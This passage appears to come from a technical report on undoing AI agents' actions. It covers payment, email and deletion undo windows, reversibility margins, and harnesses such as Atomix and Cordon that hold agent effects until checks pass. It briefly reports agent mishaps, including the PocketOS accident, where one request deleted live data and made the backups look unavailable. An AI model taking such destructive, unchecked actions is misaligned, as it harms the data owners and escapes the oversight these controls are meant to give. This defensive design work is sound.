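A task can therefore safely contain only one pivot, since a second might fail after the first had taken effect. But an irreversible step may come after the pivot if it is also retriable. The usual advice to put irreversible steps last is shorthand for a more exact rule, that they should come after everything that could still fail permanently.

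Suppose the Lisbon payment is non-refundable. The bank may also decline the card, so the payment is the pivot. The flight, hotel and car reservations come before it because the companies will cancel them on request. The email comes after it. Nobody can recall the email, but the agent can resend it until the mail server accepts it, provided the agent has checked the address beforehand. If the agent emailed first and the bank then declined the card, the client would have a confirmation for a cancelled trip.

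A rough calculation shows how much the order matters. Gray estimated in 1981 that even in a carefully managed system, at least one transaction in 100 fails because of a data-entry or authorisation error. If each step has a 1% chance of failing for good, independently of the others, then sending the email first leaves four steps that could make it false:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%

If 100 steps follow the email and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rule of sending the email last therefore matters much more for long tasks than for short ones. Following it removes this risk, though the email may still be wrong if an earlier step succeeded with the wrong dates.

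The rule also gives people more time to notice such a mistake before the irreversible step, but the undo windows of the earlier steps are running out in the meantime. If the hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours and the company takes two days to approve the payment, the free cancellation will have expired by the time the agent reaches the pivot. All the earlier windows have to stay open until the pivot has succeeded. Where the steps don't depend on each other, the agent should therefore make the booking with the longest window first and the one with the shortest window last, just before the pivot.

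### When the irreversible step has to come early

The rule works only if the agent already knows all the steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to move the order history of 10,000 customers to a new supplier's software. Nobody knows whether the new software can import the history, and the only complete test is to send the real records, with names and addresses. The agent needs the result before it can sign the contract and close the old account, so it can't leave the disclosure until last.

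If the import fails, the company will have disclosed its customers' data to a supplier it isn't going to use. The saga then ends in neither of its two intended outcomes, because the task is incomplete and the agent can't compensate for the disclosure. The company has to decide beforehand whether it would accept this third outcome.

The idea behind the rule still helps. The agent can first do every check that doesn't need the records, such as comparing prices and reading the contract, because any of these could end the task before the agent discloses anything. It can then make the irreversible step smaller by testing the import first. A file of 20 invented customers would reveal many import problems without disclosing any records. A test with 20 real customers would reveal more, but expose 0.2% of the records. The agent would send the full history only if both tests succeeded.

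After the disclosure, the agent can treat its new position as a starting point. If the contract negotiations fail, it can still return to that point by compensating for what it has done since then.

But some questions reveal sensitive information however briefly they are asked. If an agent asks a rival company whether it is for sale, the question reveals the buyer's interest and may raise the price. Reordering the steps doesn't prevent this, so someone has to judge whether the answer is worth revealing that interest and risking a higher price.

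### Holding output back until the state behind it is safe

Researchers who study how programs recover from crashes have faced another form of irreversible output. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides recovery methods into two groups. Checkpoint-based methods save a program's state from time to time and return to a saved state after a crash. Log-based methods also record events that the program can't reproduce, such as the arrival of a message, so that it can repeat its work exactly from the last checkpoint.

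Suppose a program saves a checkpoint at 10:00, sends a payment order to a bank at 10:07 and crashes at 10:09. When it restarts from the checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may pay twice. If it contains a language model, whose replies can vary, it may choose a different invoice to pay after restarting. The bank then holds the first order, but the program's restored history has no record of why it was sent.

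This is the output commit problem. The solution is to hold each output until the program can never need to roll back to a point before it. The program could save a new checkpoint just before sending the payment order, or it could log everything needed to reconstruct its state at 10:07. For an agent, that log must include the model's replies. Waiting for the next scheduled checkpoint would also work, but if checkpoints are ten minutes apart, each output would wait five minutes on average.

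Messages between programs that can all roll back don't have to wait, but then one program's crash can force others to roll back. Suppose program A sends a message to program B at 10:07 and then returns to its 10:00 checkpoint. B has now acted on a message that A's restored state has no record of sending, so B must roll back too. If B's last checkpoint was at 9:50 and it sent something to program C at 9:55, C may also have to roll back. Researchers call this the domino effect, and it resembles the cascading aborts that databases are designed to avoid.

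The rule can work perfectly for crashes because a crash destroys only what the program hasn't saved. It is much harder to apply to an agent that makes a wrong decision. If the agent chooses the wrong invoice at 10:05, a checkpoint at 10:06 preserves the mistake, and the company will still want to reverse the payment made at 10:07. Saving more often doesn't help, since the company needs to return to a point before the decision.

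Before an agent releases an irreversible payment, the harness should be able to recover the state that led to it, and a person or program should also have checked that the payment is right. Software can make the state recoverable in a fraction of a second. Checking the payment may take longer, and even a careful check may miss an error.

### Reservations and escrow

Sagas make each step final and compensate for it later if needed. An agent can instead ask each company for a temporary reservation and confirm the reservations only when all of them are in place. If one is missing, the agent cancels the others. If the agent crashes, the reservations expire.

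This reserve-confirm-cancel procedure resembles two-phase commit, but each company sets its own time limit on reservations, so a customer's broken software can't hold a room indefinitely. For the Lisbon trip, it would also have let a person or a monitoring program compare the dates of the flight, hotel and car before any booking became final.

The agent still has to fit all its confirmations into the time when every reservation is valid. Suppose the holds are as follows:

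- flight: 12:00 to 12:30
- hotel: 12:05 to 12:20
- car: 12:10 to 12:40

All three reservations are in place only from 12:10 to 12:20. If the agent confirms the flight at 12:18 and then loses its connection for five minutes, the hotel reservation expires. As in a saga, the agent must then find another room or cancel the flight. The procedure is reliable only if each company promises that a confirmation before the deadline will succeed and the agent starts early enough to retry.

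Sellers can lose money on reservations, because a hotel may turn guests away to hold a room that nobody confirms. Hotels might therefore charge for holds or keep them short if many agents began reserving rooms they didn't need.

The escrow method, which the database researcher Patrick O'Neil published in 1986, applies a similar idea to quantities that many transactions change at once. Suppose a hotel has ten identical rooms free, and three customers are in the middle of booking 3, 4 and 2 of them. With an ordinary lock on the room count, the second customer would have to wait for the first to finish. With escrow, the database sets aside each customer's rooms and works out the worst case:

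10 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 1

The final number of free rooms will be between 1 and 10, depending on which customers go through with their bookings. A fourth customer can take one room immediately, because at least one will be free whatever the others do. A request for two rooms has to wait or fail. If the customer with 4 rooms backs out, the database adds them back and 5 are certainly free. The database does not count rooms from a cancellation as free until the cancellation commits.

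Escrow therefore allows an exact undo while other people keep working, which neither a saved copy nor a saga can guarantee. It works because the rooms are interchangeable and no customer needs to know the exact total. It would not protect a guest who wants a particular room, or solve the pricing problem in the earlier example if the hotel based its price on the number of rooms not yet set aside. Gray described a commercial database that already used the fact that additions and subtractions can be done in any order, and wrote that no one knew how far the method would generalise. For agents, escrow suits budgets and stock levels well, but not most documents and messages, because they are not quantities.

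### Undoing the past few days of a mail server

System operators also make mistakes that they discover only after users have done a lot of work worth keeping. Suppose a mail server's operator installs a faulty spam filter on Monday that deletes customers' orders until somebody notices on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would bring back the old settings but lose two days of everyone's mail. A saga would need a compensation for every wrongly deleted message, and the filter may not have kept copies.

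Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a mail server that could recover from such mistakes. It logs users' actions and incoming mail. The operator returns the server's storage to an earlier state, repairs the fault, and has the server replay the logged activity. In the example, the operator would return the server to its state on Monday, remove the faulty filter, and have the server redeliver two days of mail and repeat the users' own deletions and changes.

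Replaying later events on the mail server under the repaired settings keeps the users' work and also corrects some indirect effects that a compensation would leave in place. The prototype slowed the server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of the log. But it was a proof of concept for one kind of service, whose activity is unusually easy to record and replay.

The length of the log limits the undo window. If the disk holds 14 days of activity, an operator who discovers a faulty filter after three weeks can't recover the first week's orders by replaying the log. The replay also takes time, which counts towards the undo time in the reversibility margin.

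Users have already seen the mail as it was before the repair. After the replay, a message that somebody read on Tuesday may be gone, or an order from Monday may appear in an inbox its owner had already checked. Brown and Patterson therefore had the system track and compensate for the differences that users could notice. A mail server could leave a note explaining why a message has appeared or disappeared.

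A note helps the user understand the inbox, but it can't undo what the user did in the meantime. If an employee told a customer on Tuesday that no order had arrived, and the server recovers the order on Wednesday, the customer may already have bought the goods elsewhere. The employee can only write again and apologise.

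## How long payments, messages and deletions can be undone

How long someone can undo a digital action depends mostly on rules that banks, card networks and software companies wrote for human users. The table lists common time limits, which ranged from zero to more than a year in late 2026.

| Action | Mechanism | Window | Who can trigger the undo | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
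| Online card payment, authorised only | Cancelling the hold | Until the merchant collects the money, usually 7 days at most | Merchant | No charge, though the bank may take days to free the money |
| Card payment, collected | Refund | Set by the merchant's terms or consumer law | Merchant, at the buyer's request | A purchase and a refund on record, perhaps a fee |
| Card payment, collected | Chargeback | Usually 120 days, on listed grounds | Cardholder's bank | A dispute that the merchant can contest |
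| SEPA direct debit (euro payments), standard scheme | Refund | 8 weeks for any reason, 13 months if unauthorised | Payer, through the bank | Any debt to the payee |
| US bank debit (ACH) | Return of an unauthorised debit | 60 days for consumers, usually 2 banking days for companies | Payer's bank | Any debt to the payee |
| Instant payment (FedNow, SEPA Instant) | None, only a request to send the money back | Zero | Recipient or recipient's bank | The whole loss, if they refuse |
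| Bitcoin transfer | Replacing it before a block includes it | About 10 minutes on average | Sender | A fee |
| Email in Gmail | Delay before sending | 5 to 30 seconds | Sender | A draft |
| Email within one organisation in Outlook | Recall | 365 days by default | Sender | Manual forwards and whatever people have read |
| WhatsApp message | Deletion for everyone | About 2 days | Sender | A notice, and whatever people have read or copied |
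| Deleted file in Google Drive | Trash folder | 30 days | Owner | Nothing |
| Overwritten file in Google Drive | Version history | Typically 30 days or 100 versions | Anyone who can edit the file | Later edits, in the history only |
| Encryption key at AWS | Waiting period before destruction | 7 to 30 days | The key's administrators | Failures from the days when nobody could use the key |
| File edited by Claude Code | Checkpoint | About 30 days, 100 latest checkpoints | User | Changes made through shell commands |

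### A card payment from hold to chargeback

Suppose the Lisbon agent rents a car for 240 euros and pays by card. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* describes two stages in such a payment. The bank that issued the card first sets 240 euros aside (authorisation), and the rental company later collects the money (capture). If the company cancels before capture, or never captures, the bank releases the 240 euros and the buyer pays nothing, which is closer to a true rollback than most payments allow.

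A hold on an online purchase lasts 7 days with the main American card brands. For Visa payments that the merchant initiates, such as a subscription renewal, it lasts only 4 days and 18 hours. Some other methods allow more time, such as Klarna, which gives the merchant about 28 days. ACH and SEPA debits don't allow holds.

These figures are upper limits, and the merchant decides when to capture. Many shops capture immediately, which leaves the buyer no time to cancel the hold. According to WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* for its online-shop software, some configurations capture agents' orders automatically even when the shop has chosen to capture later. A company therefore can't assume it has a week to cancel what its agent bought.

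After capture, the merchant can only compensate the buyer with a refund. The buyer's right to one depends on the merchant's terms and on consumer law. EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but it excludes hotel rooms and rental cars for specific dates and doesn't cover purchases by companies, so it wouldn't apply to the Lisbon trip.

If the merchant refuses, the cardholder can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback. Visa's 2024 guide for merchants sets out the steps. The bank checks whether the card network's rules allow a dispute. If they do, it sends the transaction back to the merchant's bank, which takes the money from the merchant's account. The merchant can accept this or reply with evidence. A merchant who can't rebut the claim bears the loss, and may lose the goods as well.

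The usual time limit for disputing a card payment is 120 days. Quavo's *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7*, a software vendor's copy of one of Visa's rules, shows that the 120 days can start when the buyer received or expected to receive the purchase, but the dispute must be filed within 540 days of the payment. For returned goods, the bank must first wait 15 days to give the merchant time to refund the buyer voluntarily.

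The grounds for a chargeback are fraud, missing authorisation, processing errors and consumer complaints, such as goods that never arrived. An agent's own mistake doesn't fit any of these well. If an agent books a rental car for June instead of July, the cardholder has still authorised it to use the card, and the rental company has charged the right price and had a car ready in June. Visa allows disputes over duplicate processing, where one purchase is charged twice, but if an agent loses its connection, retries and buys a second seat on a flight, the airline can show that it sold two seats.

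If the person cancels the June car within the rental company's terms and the company keeps the money anyway, the bank can still dispute the payment through a chargeback. A chargeback doesn't entitle the person to a refund that the terms don't allow.

### Bank debits, instant payments and cryptocurrency

In a bank debit, the payee collects money from the payer's account with the payer's permission. Under the standard SEPA scheme for euro debits, payers can get their money back within eight weeks without giving a reason. A separate scheme for businesses gives no refund for debits they authorised. In the United States, banks have 60 days to return an unauthorised debit from a household's account, but usually only two banking days for a company's. An agent that manages a company's account therefore has much less time to reverse a debit than one that pays a household's bills, even though its payments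 are probably larger.

FedNow, run by the US Federal Reserve, moves money between banks within seconds at any hour. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), settlement becomes final when the service records the debit or credit, or when it sends notice of the credit, whichever comes first. The receiving bank must then normally make the money available within a few seconds. It may accept a payment without posting it to the customer's account while it runs checks, for example against sanctions lists, but this delay doesn't give the sender a right to cancel.

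The sender's bank can ask for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) list one message for requesting a return and another for making it. But the return is a new payment that depends on the receiving side. Visions Federal Credit Union warns members that instant payments are irrevocable and that it can't guarantee it will recover the money if they enter the wrong account number.

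SEPA Instant payments in euros arrive within ten seconds and are just as hard to get back. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer confirms a transfer. This check could catch an agent's payment to the wrong account before it is sent, provided that the harness stops when the name and number don't match.

A person who sends bitcoin can try to replace the transfer until it enters a block (a batch of confirmed transfers), which takes about ten minutes on average. After a few more blocks, reversal is practically impossible, and only the recipient can return the money. The companies behind some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze tokens at a given address, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't by itself return them to the sender.

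### Getting money back from somebody else

Reversing a payment takes the money back from the recipient, while reimbursement leaves the recipient with the money and someone else covers the loss. This difference matters for measuring an agent's stopping distance, even though the payer may not care about it. If a company's agent sends 2,000 euros to a fraudster and the bank reimburses the company, the bank loses the 2,000 euros instead of the company, and the total loss is the same.

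Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many people whom fraudsters tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme doesn't cover payments sent to the wrong account by mistake, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent mixed up two account numbers.

Chargebacks can also just shift a loss from one party to another. If a hotel held a room for a guest who never came, and the guest's bank wrongly upholds a fraud claim, the guest gets the money back and the hotel loses a night's income. Estimates of the harm an agent can do should therefore include losses to merchants and banks, or a generous refund scheme will make a careless agent look safe.

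### What agent payment protocols record

Google's AP2 is a protocol for payments by agents, and more than 60 firms supported it at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a person has authorised. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

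Under AP2, a person who is present sees the final basket and approves it. If the person is absent, they approve limits in advance, called an open mandate, and the agent later signs for a specific purchase. Before completing the sale, the merchant must check that the purchase meets the limits it has received. The agent may not use another open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the previous one, which makes it harder to buy the same thing twice. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. This limits how long the agent can buy but doesn't give the person more time to cancel.

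Suppose the person has approved "a rental car in Lisbon, 14 to 17 July, under 300 euros", in a form that the merchant's software can check. The merchant would have to reject the June booking, and the mistake would cost nothing. However, the agent itself drafts the limits that the person approves. If it has taken the June dates from an old message, it will put them in the draft, and the merchant will accept the booking unless the person notices the mistake.

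If the limits are only "a rental car in Lisbon, under 300 euros", the June booking satisfies them, and the signed mandate becomes good evidence against the buyer. PayPal expects AP2's mandates to give merchants stronger protection in disputes. That would help against dishonest buyers but make an honest mistake harder to undo.

AP2 has no step for cancelling or refunding a purchase. It specifies how to verify mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but leaves others to resolve it.

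The card networks have concentrated on identifying agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, helps merchants distinguish verified agents from malicious bots. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, Visa's public rules have expressly covered agents' purchases since April 2026, while Mastercard deals with them in product programmes such as Agent Pay and not in its public processing rules.

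TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that Visa's rules hold the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require defined payment instructions, and order confirmations must be kept for 120 days. If those 120 days run from the order, the confirmation for a trip booked on 10 January may be gone by 10 May. But if the trip begins on 14 July, the buyer may still be able to dispute the payment in November.

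Neither network's public dispute guides list an agent's mistake as a ground for dispute. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* describes an agent that books the wrong flight within its spending limit. The card is valid and the airline has charged correctly, so asking whether the cardholder authorised the payment, as banks usually do, does little to resolve the dispute. The bank would need to know what the person asked for and how the agent interpreted it, which an order confirmation doesn't record. TinyFish is a vendor, but Visa has written that purchases without a human present need new liability frameworks.

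*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft, proposes a dispute protocol for transactions between agents. It starts from the principle that a valid signature doesn't prove that a party has fulfilled a contract. The draft was due to expire in October 2026, and the protocol would need merchants and banks to adopt it.

### Undo send, recall and deletion for everyone

Gmail's "Undo" button works because Gmail hasn't sent the email yet. It waits five seconds by default, and users can extend the delay to 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* more accurately describes this as a delayed send, because the message can't be recalled once the delay is over.

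The delay applies only to mail sent from Gmail's own interface, so an agent that sends mail through Google's API doesn't get it. Google has been more cautious with its own connector for agents, which entered preview in April 2026. The connector can read, label and draft emails but can't send or delete them, according to Drag's *Gmail MCP Server*, a vendor's guide from July. A person has to open the draft and press Send, so they have as long as they like to cancel the email.

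The connector requests a permission that Google's interface also accepts for sending mail. The restriction therefore comes from the connector's list of tools, and other software with the same access token could send mail.

Outlook's recall tries to delete a message after delivery. Microsoft says the current version succeeds over 90% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the old one, partly because it can remove messages that people have already read. By default, it works on messages up to 365 days old, and administrators can set any limit from five minutes to ten years, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*.

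Even a successful recall leaves copies behind. Those listed in Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* include messages that a recipient forwarded manually, messages that were automatically sent outside the organisation, and copies under a legal hold. A recipient who has already read confidential information, such as a price, will also still know it after the recall.

According to the same page, the system drops the recall request after processing it, and the message log then shows the status "Failed" whether or not the recall worked. Only a more detailed record shows the true result. An agent that reads only the status could conclude that a successful recall had failed and write to the recipients about an email they no longer have.

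Until recently, Outlook couldn't recall emails sent to another organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a feature that can, with a rollout planned for August and September. The recipient's organisation has to switch it on and add the sender's organisation to a list of trusted ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) recommends protecting confidential emails with encryption that limits who can open them. In the Lisbon example, an agent should still treat the email to the client as irreversible unless somebody has confirmed that recall works between the two companies.

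WhatsApp users can delete a message for everyone up to two days after sending it, and the recipient then sees a note that the sender deleted something, according to Which?'s *WhatsApp tips and tricks*. Pocket-lint's *WhatsApp now lets you delete sent messages* reports that the limit was originally seven minutes and later about an hour. The longer limit helps when nobody has opened the message, but if the recipient reads it after one minute, the sender had only that minute to delete it unread under any of the three limits.

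### Deleted files, old versions and backups

Many programs have one delete command that can be undone for a time and another that is permanent. In the Gmail API, one command moves a message to the trash, where it normally stays for 30 days, and another deletes it permanently. A third command, available since 2016 according to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, permanently deletes many messages at once. An agent that tidies an inbox should have access only to the trash command. Similarly, deleting a file in a desktop window usually sends it to the recycle bin, but deleting it with a shell command usually does not.

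Version history protects against overwriting. Google Drive typically keeps older versions of an uploaded file for 30 days or until there are 100 newer ones. An agent that saves every few seconds could create 100 newer versions in minutes and lose the last good one, so a limit that suits a person may be far too low for an agent.

A snapshot records a whole disk or database at one moment. The protection snapshots provide depends on how often the system takes them and how long it keeps them. Suppose a company takes a snapshot every midnight and keeps each for 14 days. If an agent enters a wrong tax rate and nobody notices for 15 days, every remaining snapshot contains the wrong rate.

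Destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable. AWS therefore waits 30 days by default, and at least 7, before destroying a customer's key. During the wait, nobody can use the key, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Programs that need the key fail immediately, so people learn of a mistaken deletion while they can still undo it.

A backup only helps if the same mistake can't reach it. In the PocketOS accident, one request deleted the live data and made the backups look unavailable too. A backup can also share the original's password or encryption key, and a synchronised copy repeats a deletion within seconds. To find these weaknesses, a company can list every command and password that could be used to destroy both the original and the copy. Some storage services also let the owner lock a backup so that even an administrator can't delete it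 for a fixed period.

The checkpoints in coding tools are much weaker than backups. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind misses changes made by shell commands. It also skips files that are symbolic or hard links (extra names for a file stored elsewhere) and warns the user about them. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

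Other tools have similar gaps. Checkpoints in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents cover only changes made with three editing tools, according to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. WorkBuddy's coding tool can't undo some changes, such as deleting a file with the ordinary shell command, according to the company's *Checkpointing (Beta)*. In the coding tool Kiro, checkpoints last only for the current session and don't cover files outside the working directory. None of these would safely replace a backup against a script like the one that deleted 48,218 files.

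### Three margins

The reversibility margin is the time left in the window after somebody has noticed the action, decided to undo it and undone it. The following examples assume that the email user is attentive, that the customer who was debited reads a bank statement once a month, and that the company's programs use the key every day.

| Action | Window | Notice | Decision | Undo | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
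| Email in Gmail, longest delay | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| SEPA direct debit, standard scheme | 56 days | 31 days | 7 days | 1 day | 17 days |
| Deletion of an AWS key, default wait | 30 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 27 days |

The email margin is positive only because the person is looking at the screen. With Gmail's default delay of 5 seconds, the margin falls to minus 22 seconds. A person who is away at lunch would return too late to cancel the email at either setting.

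The margin allows for some delay in noticing the debit, but not for a customer who checks the account only every three months. If they notice after 92 days, the margin is 56 − (92 + 7 + 1) = −44 days. They would then have to show that the debit was unauthorised, which is difficult if they had told the agent to set it up.

The margin for the key, which seems the safest of the three, depends on how often somebody uses the key. If it protects only an archive that the company opens every 90 days, nobody may notice until day 90, and the margin is 30 − (90 + 1 + 1) = −62 days. Rarely used data often have no other copy. Testing such keys weekly would cut the notice time to 7 days and restore the margin to 21 days.

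### What long windows cost

Even if longer windows are safer, the main objection to giving one to every payment and deletion is that the extra time usually burdens someone else. A buyer who can reverse a payment after eight weeks can receive the goods and then take the money back. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and attributes billions in avoidable costs to fraudulent disputes and inefficient handling (Visa, 2026).

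This is weaker evidence of growing fraud than it appears. The total includes honest complaints, and Visa published it while launching tools for handling disputes. The number of Visa payments also grew considerably in those years, probably faster than disputes did. But a merchant who loses both the goods and the money has good reason to prefer final payments.

Waiting also ties up money. If a seller could use each payment only after eight weeks and borrowed at 8% a year to cover the gap, the delay would cost 8% × 56/365, or about 1.2% of every sale. At a 3% profit margin, that is two-fifths of the profit. The seller could ship immediately and pay this cost, or ship after eight weeks and lose most of its customers.

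Keeping deleted data recoverable often reduces privacy. A hospital that keeps deleted records for 90 days can recover from an agent's mistake, but a thief who breaks in on day 60 can steal records that the patients believed were gone. European law generally requires organisations to erase personal data without undue delay after a valid request. A long recall window for messages can also harm recipients, because a person who sends a threat can later remove it from the recipient's mailbox.

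These are strong objections to a single long window for everything, but the window can vary with the amount and the risk. Card networks already do this to some extent. Airwallex's *Place a hold on a payment method* says Visa reserves its extended 30-day holds for cruises, lodging and vehicle rental, where the final price may be unknown for weeks. British banks can delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

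A company could set similar rules for its own agent. Suppose that each month the agent makes 900 payments of 20 euros, 90 of 200 euros and 10 of 5,000 euros, a total of 86,000 euros. Holding only the ten largest until the next working morning would delay 1% of the payments and protect 58% of the money. The company would hold them before they reached the bank, so it could cancel them without the recipients' consent.

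The threshold would not stop an agent from losing 5,000 euros in 250 payments of 20 euros each, so the company would also have to check the total paid to each recipient. Amounts are no use for messages, since an email with a patient's diagnosis costs nothing to send. A rule for messages has to depend on what they contain and who will receive them, which a program will judge less reliably than it can compare two numbers.

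## Systems that hold an agent's actions back until they are checked

A company that holds its agent's largest payments until the next morning needs software that can delay an action and cancel it cleanly. Since 2025, several research groups have built software that does this for whole tasks. It sits between the model and its tools, holds back the effects it can, and releases them once the task passes its checks.

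There is still little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents that keep working across sessions, classified 435 works and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 offered any kind of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored data had gone wrong, or what resources it took. The count of 27 is approximate, because a second person labelled a sample and agreed with the first on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also includes works on restoring an agent's memory and compensating for a half-finished workflow, so fewer than 27 deal with reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey's searches deliberately targeted topics such as rollback, so 27 of 435 (6%) probably overstates rollback's share of research on agents' memory.

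### How Atomix handles a task

Most harnesses treat a tool's effect as final as soon as the tool returns. Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to separate running a tool from making its effect permanent. This separation matters most when several agents work at once.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel order 4417, while the customer's partner asks a second agent to change the delivery address. Both agents read the order, see that it is open and make their changes. The shop could end up with a cancelled order and a parcel on its way to the new address.

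Atomix gives the tasks numbers, say 7 for the cancellation and 8 for the address change. Suppose also that the shop's developer has set up order changes so that Atomix can hold them back. Task 8 then goes through five steps:

1. While the agent works, a small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, records what the call reads and what it will change. The record for task 8 shows that it read version 12 of order 4417, and that it will change the order and email the partner.
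2. When every call has returned, the harness seals the record, which means that nothing more may be added. If a late call tries to add something, Atomix aborts the task.
3. The task waits until no earlier work on order 4417 can still arrive.
4. Atomix checks that what the task read is still current, and runs any check of its own that the developer has supplied.
5. The task commits or aborts.

For the third step, Atomix keeps a counter *F* for every resource, such as an order or a file. A task with number *e* may commit only if:

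F(r) ≥ e for every resource *r* that the task read or will change

The harness may raise the counter of order 4417 to 8 only after every lower-numbered task that touches the order has committed or aborted. Task 8 therefore waits for task 7, but a task on a different order does not. When the cancellation commits, the order moves to version 13. Task 8 had read version 12, so Atomix aborts and reruns it, and this time the agent finds the order cancelled.

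In 100 simulated runs with four agents working on the same order, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, compared with about five per run when nothing coordinated the agents. Locking everything for the length of each task also prevented conflicts, but it made the agents wait 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders.

This protection depends on the harness raising the counters at the right moment. In a test of 200 tasks by Mohammadi and colleagues, all 200 committed in the wrong order when the harness raised the counters too early, and all 200 got stuck when it never raised them. One hung agent can therefore block all other work on the same order until a time limit expires.

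What happens to an effect before and after the decision depends on how the developer has classified it.

| Kind of effect | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | At commit | At abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel reservation | Immediately | The real answer | The effect becomes final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | At commit | A note that the change is staged | Atomix makes the change | Atomix drops it |
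| Irreversible, such as an email | At commit | A note that the call is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix drops it |

In the Lisbon example, the agent would reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately and get real booking references, while the system held back the email. This is a saga with the email delayed, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to send it last.

### How well Atomix recovered from failures

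To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 30 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. With Atomix, 17 of the 30 tasks (57%) succeeded cleanly. Checkpoint-and-replay, which saves the state of the workflow and repeats calls after a failure, succeeded cleanly in 16 (53%), a statistical tie with Atomix. The other six methods succeeded cleanly in between 0% and 7% of tasks.

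They repeated the test on web and desktop tasks, and ran a separate one with emails. In the email test, an agent prepared a message and its task then had to be abandoned for one of five reasons, such as a tool failing or the information it had read being out of date. There were 100 attempts for each reason.

| Method | Shop tasks | Web tasks | Desktop tasks | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
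| Atomix | 57% | 57% | 37% | 0 |
| Checkpoint-and-replay | 53% | 53% | 37% | 200 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 3% | 48% | 32% | 0 |
| Reserve-confirm-cancel | 3% | 18% | 6% | 0 |
| Saga | 7% | 10% | 4% | 400 |
| No protection | 0% | 3% | 0% | 500 |

The very large gap between Atomix and most of its rivals is partly due to the shop tasks. On web and desktop tasks, a method that combines locks, a log and rollback came within about ten percentage points of Atomix. The web tests used only ten different tasks and the desktop tests only seven, so the differences between the top three methods there are weak evidence of which is better.

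The email test shows the difference between Atomix and checkpoint-and-replay much more clearly. Repeating a call is harmless when the shop's software can recognise the repetition, but a sent email can't be taken back. Atomix let through none of the 500 invalid emails, so the true rate at which it lets them through is below 0.74% with 95% confidence. It wasn't simply blocking everything, since it sent all 500 valid emails in a companion test. Two of the rivals did equally well in both tests, but a developer has to write about 50 lines of code per tool for one and about 30 for the other, compared with 17 for Atomix.

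How much Atomix helps also depends on the type of fault. At a fault rate of 10%, when the only fault was a lost reply (the tool had acted but the agent saw an error), 63% of shop tasks succeeded with Atomix and 30% without protection. When the only fault was that calls arrived twice, the unprotected agent did best, with 73% against 67% for Atomix. When faults came in bursts of three, Atomix led by only 67% to 60%. The researchers chose the 30% fault rate as a stress test, and real services seldom fail that often.

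Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of all the rival methods and ran them in the same harness. This makes the comparison more even, but the results are weak evidence about commercial products built on the same ideas. The model they tested is also old. A current one is more likely to check whether a lost booking went through before repeating it, which would probably narrow the gap in task success. The email results should change less with a newer model, because they depend on the code around the model.

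None of these tests measures whether an action is right. Atomix would have committed the June car booking, since the rental company accepted it and no other task conflicted with it. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the system 22 tasks with invalid content, it committed all 22. It committed none after they added a check for that content, but someone has to write that check.

### How Cordon checks a whole task

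*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this check. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message to the engineers on duty. Each call is reasonable on its own, but the key, or something derived from it, can pass from the log to the summary and then to the message. A program that inspects one call at a time can easily miss this.

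Cordon records these connections while the agent works. It gives every result an identifier and links anything the agent later makes from that result back to it. The summary stays linked to the log even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

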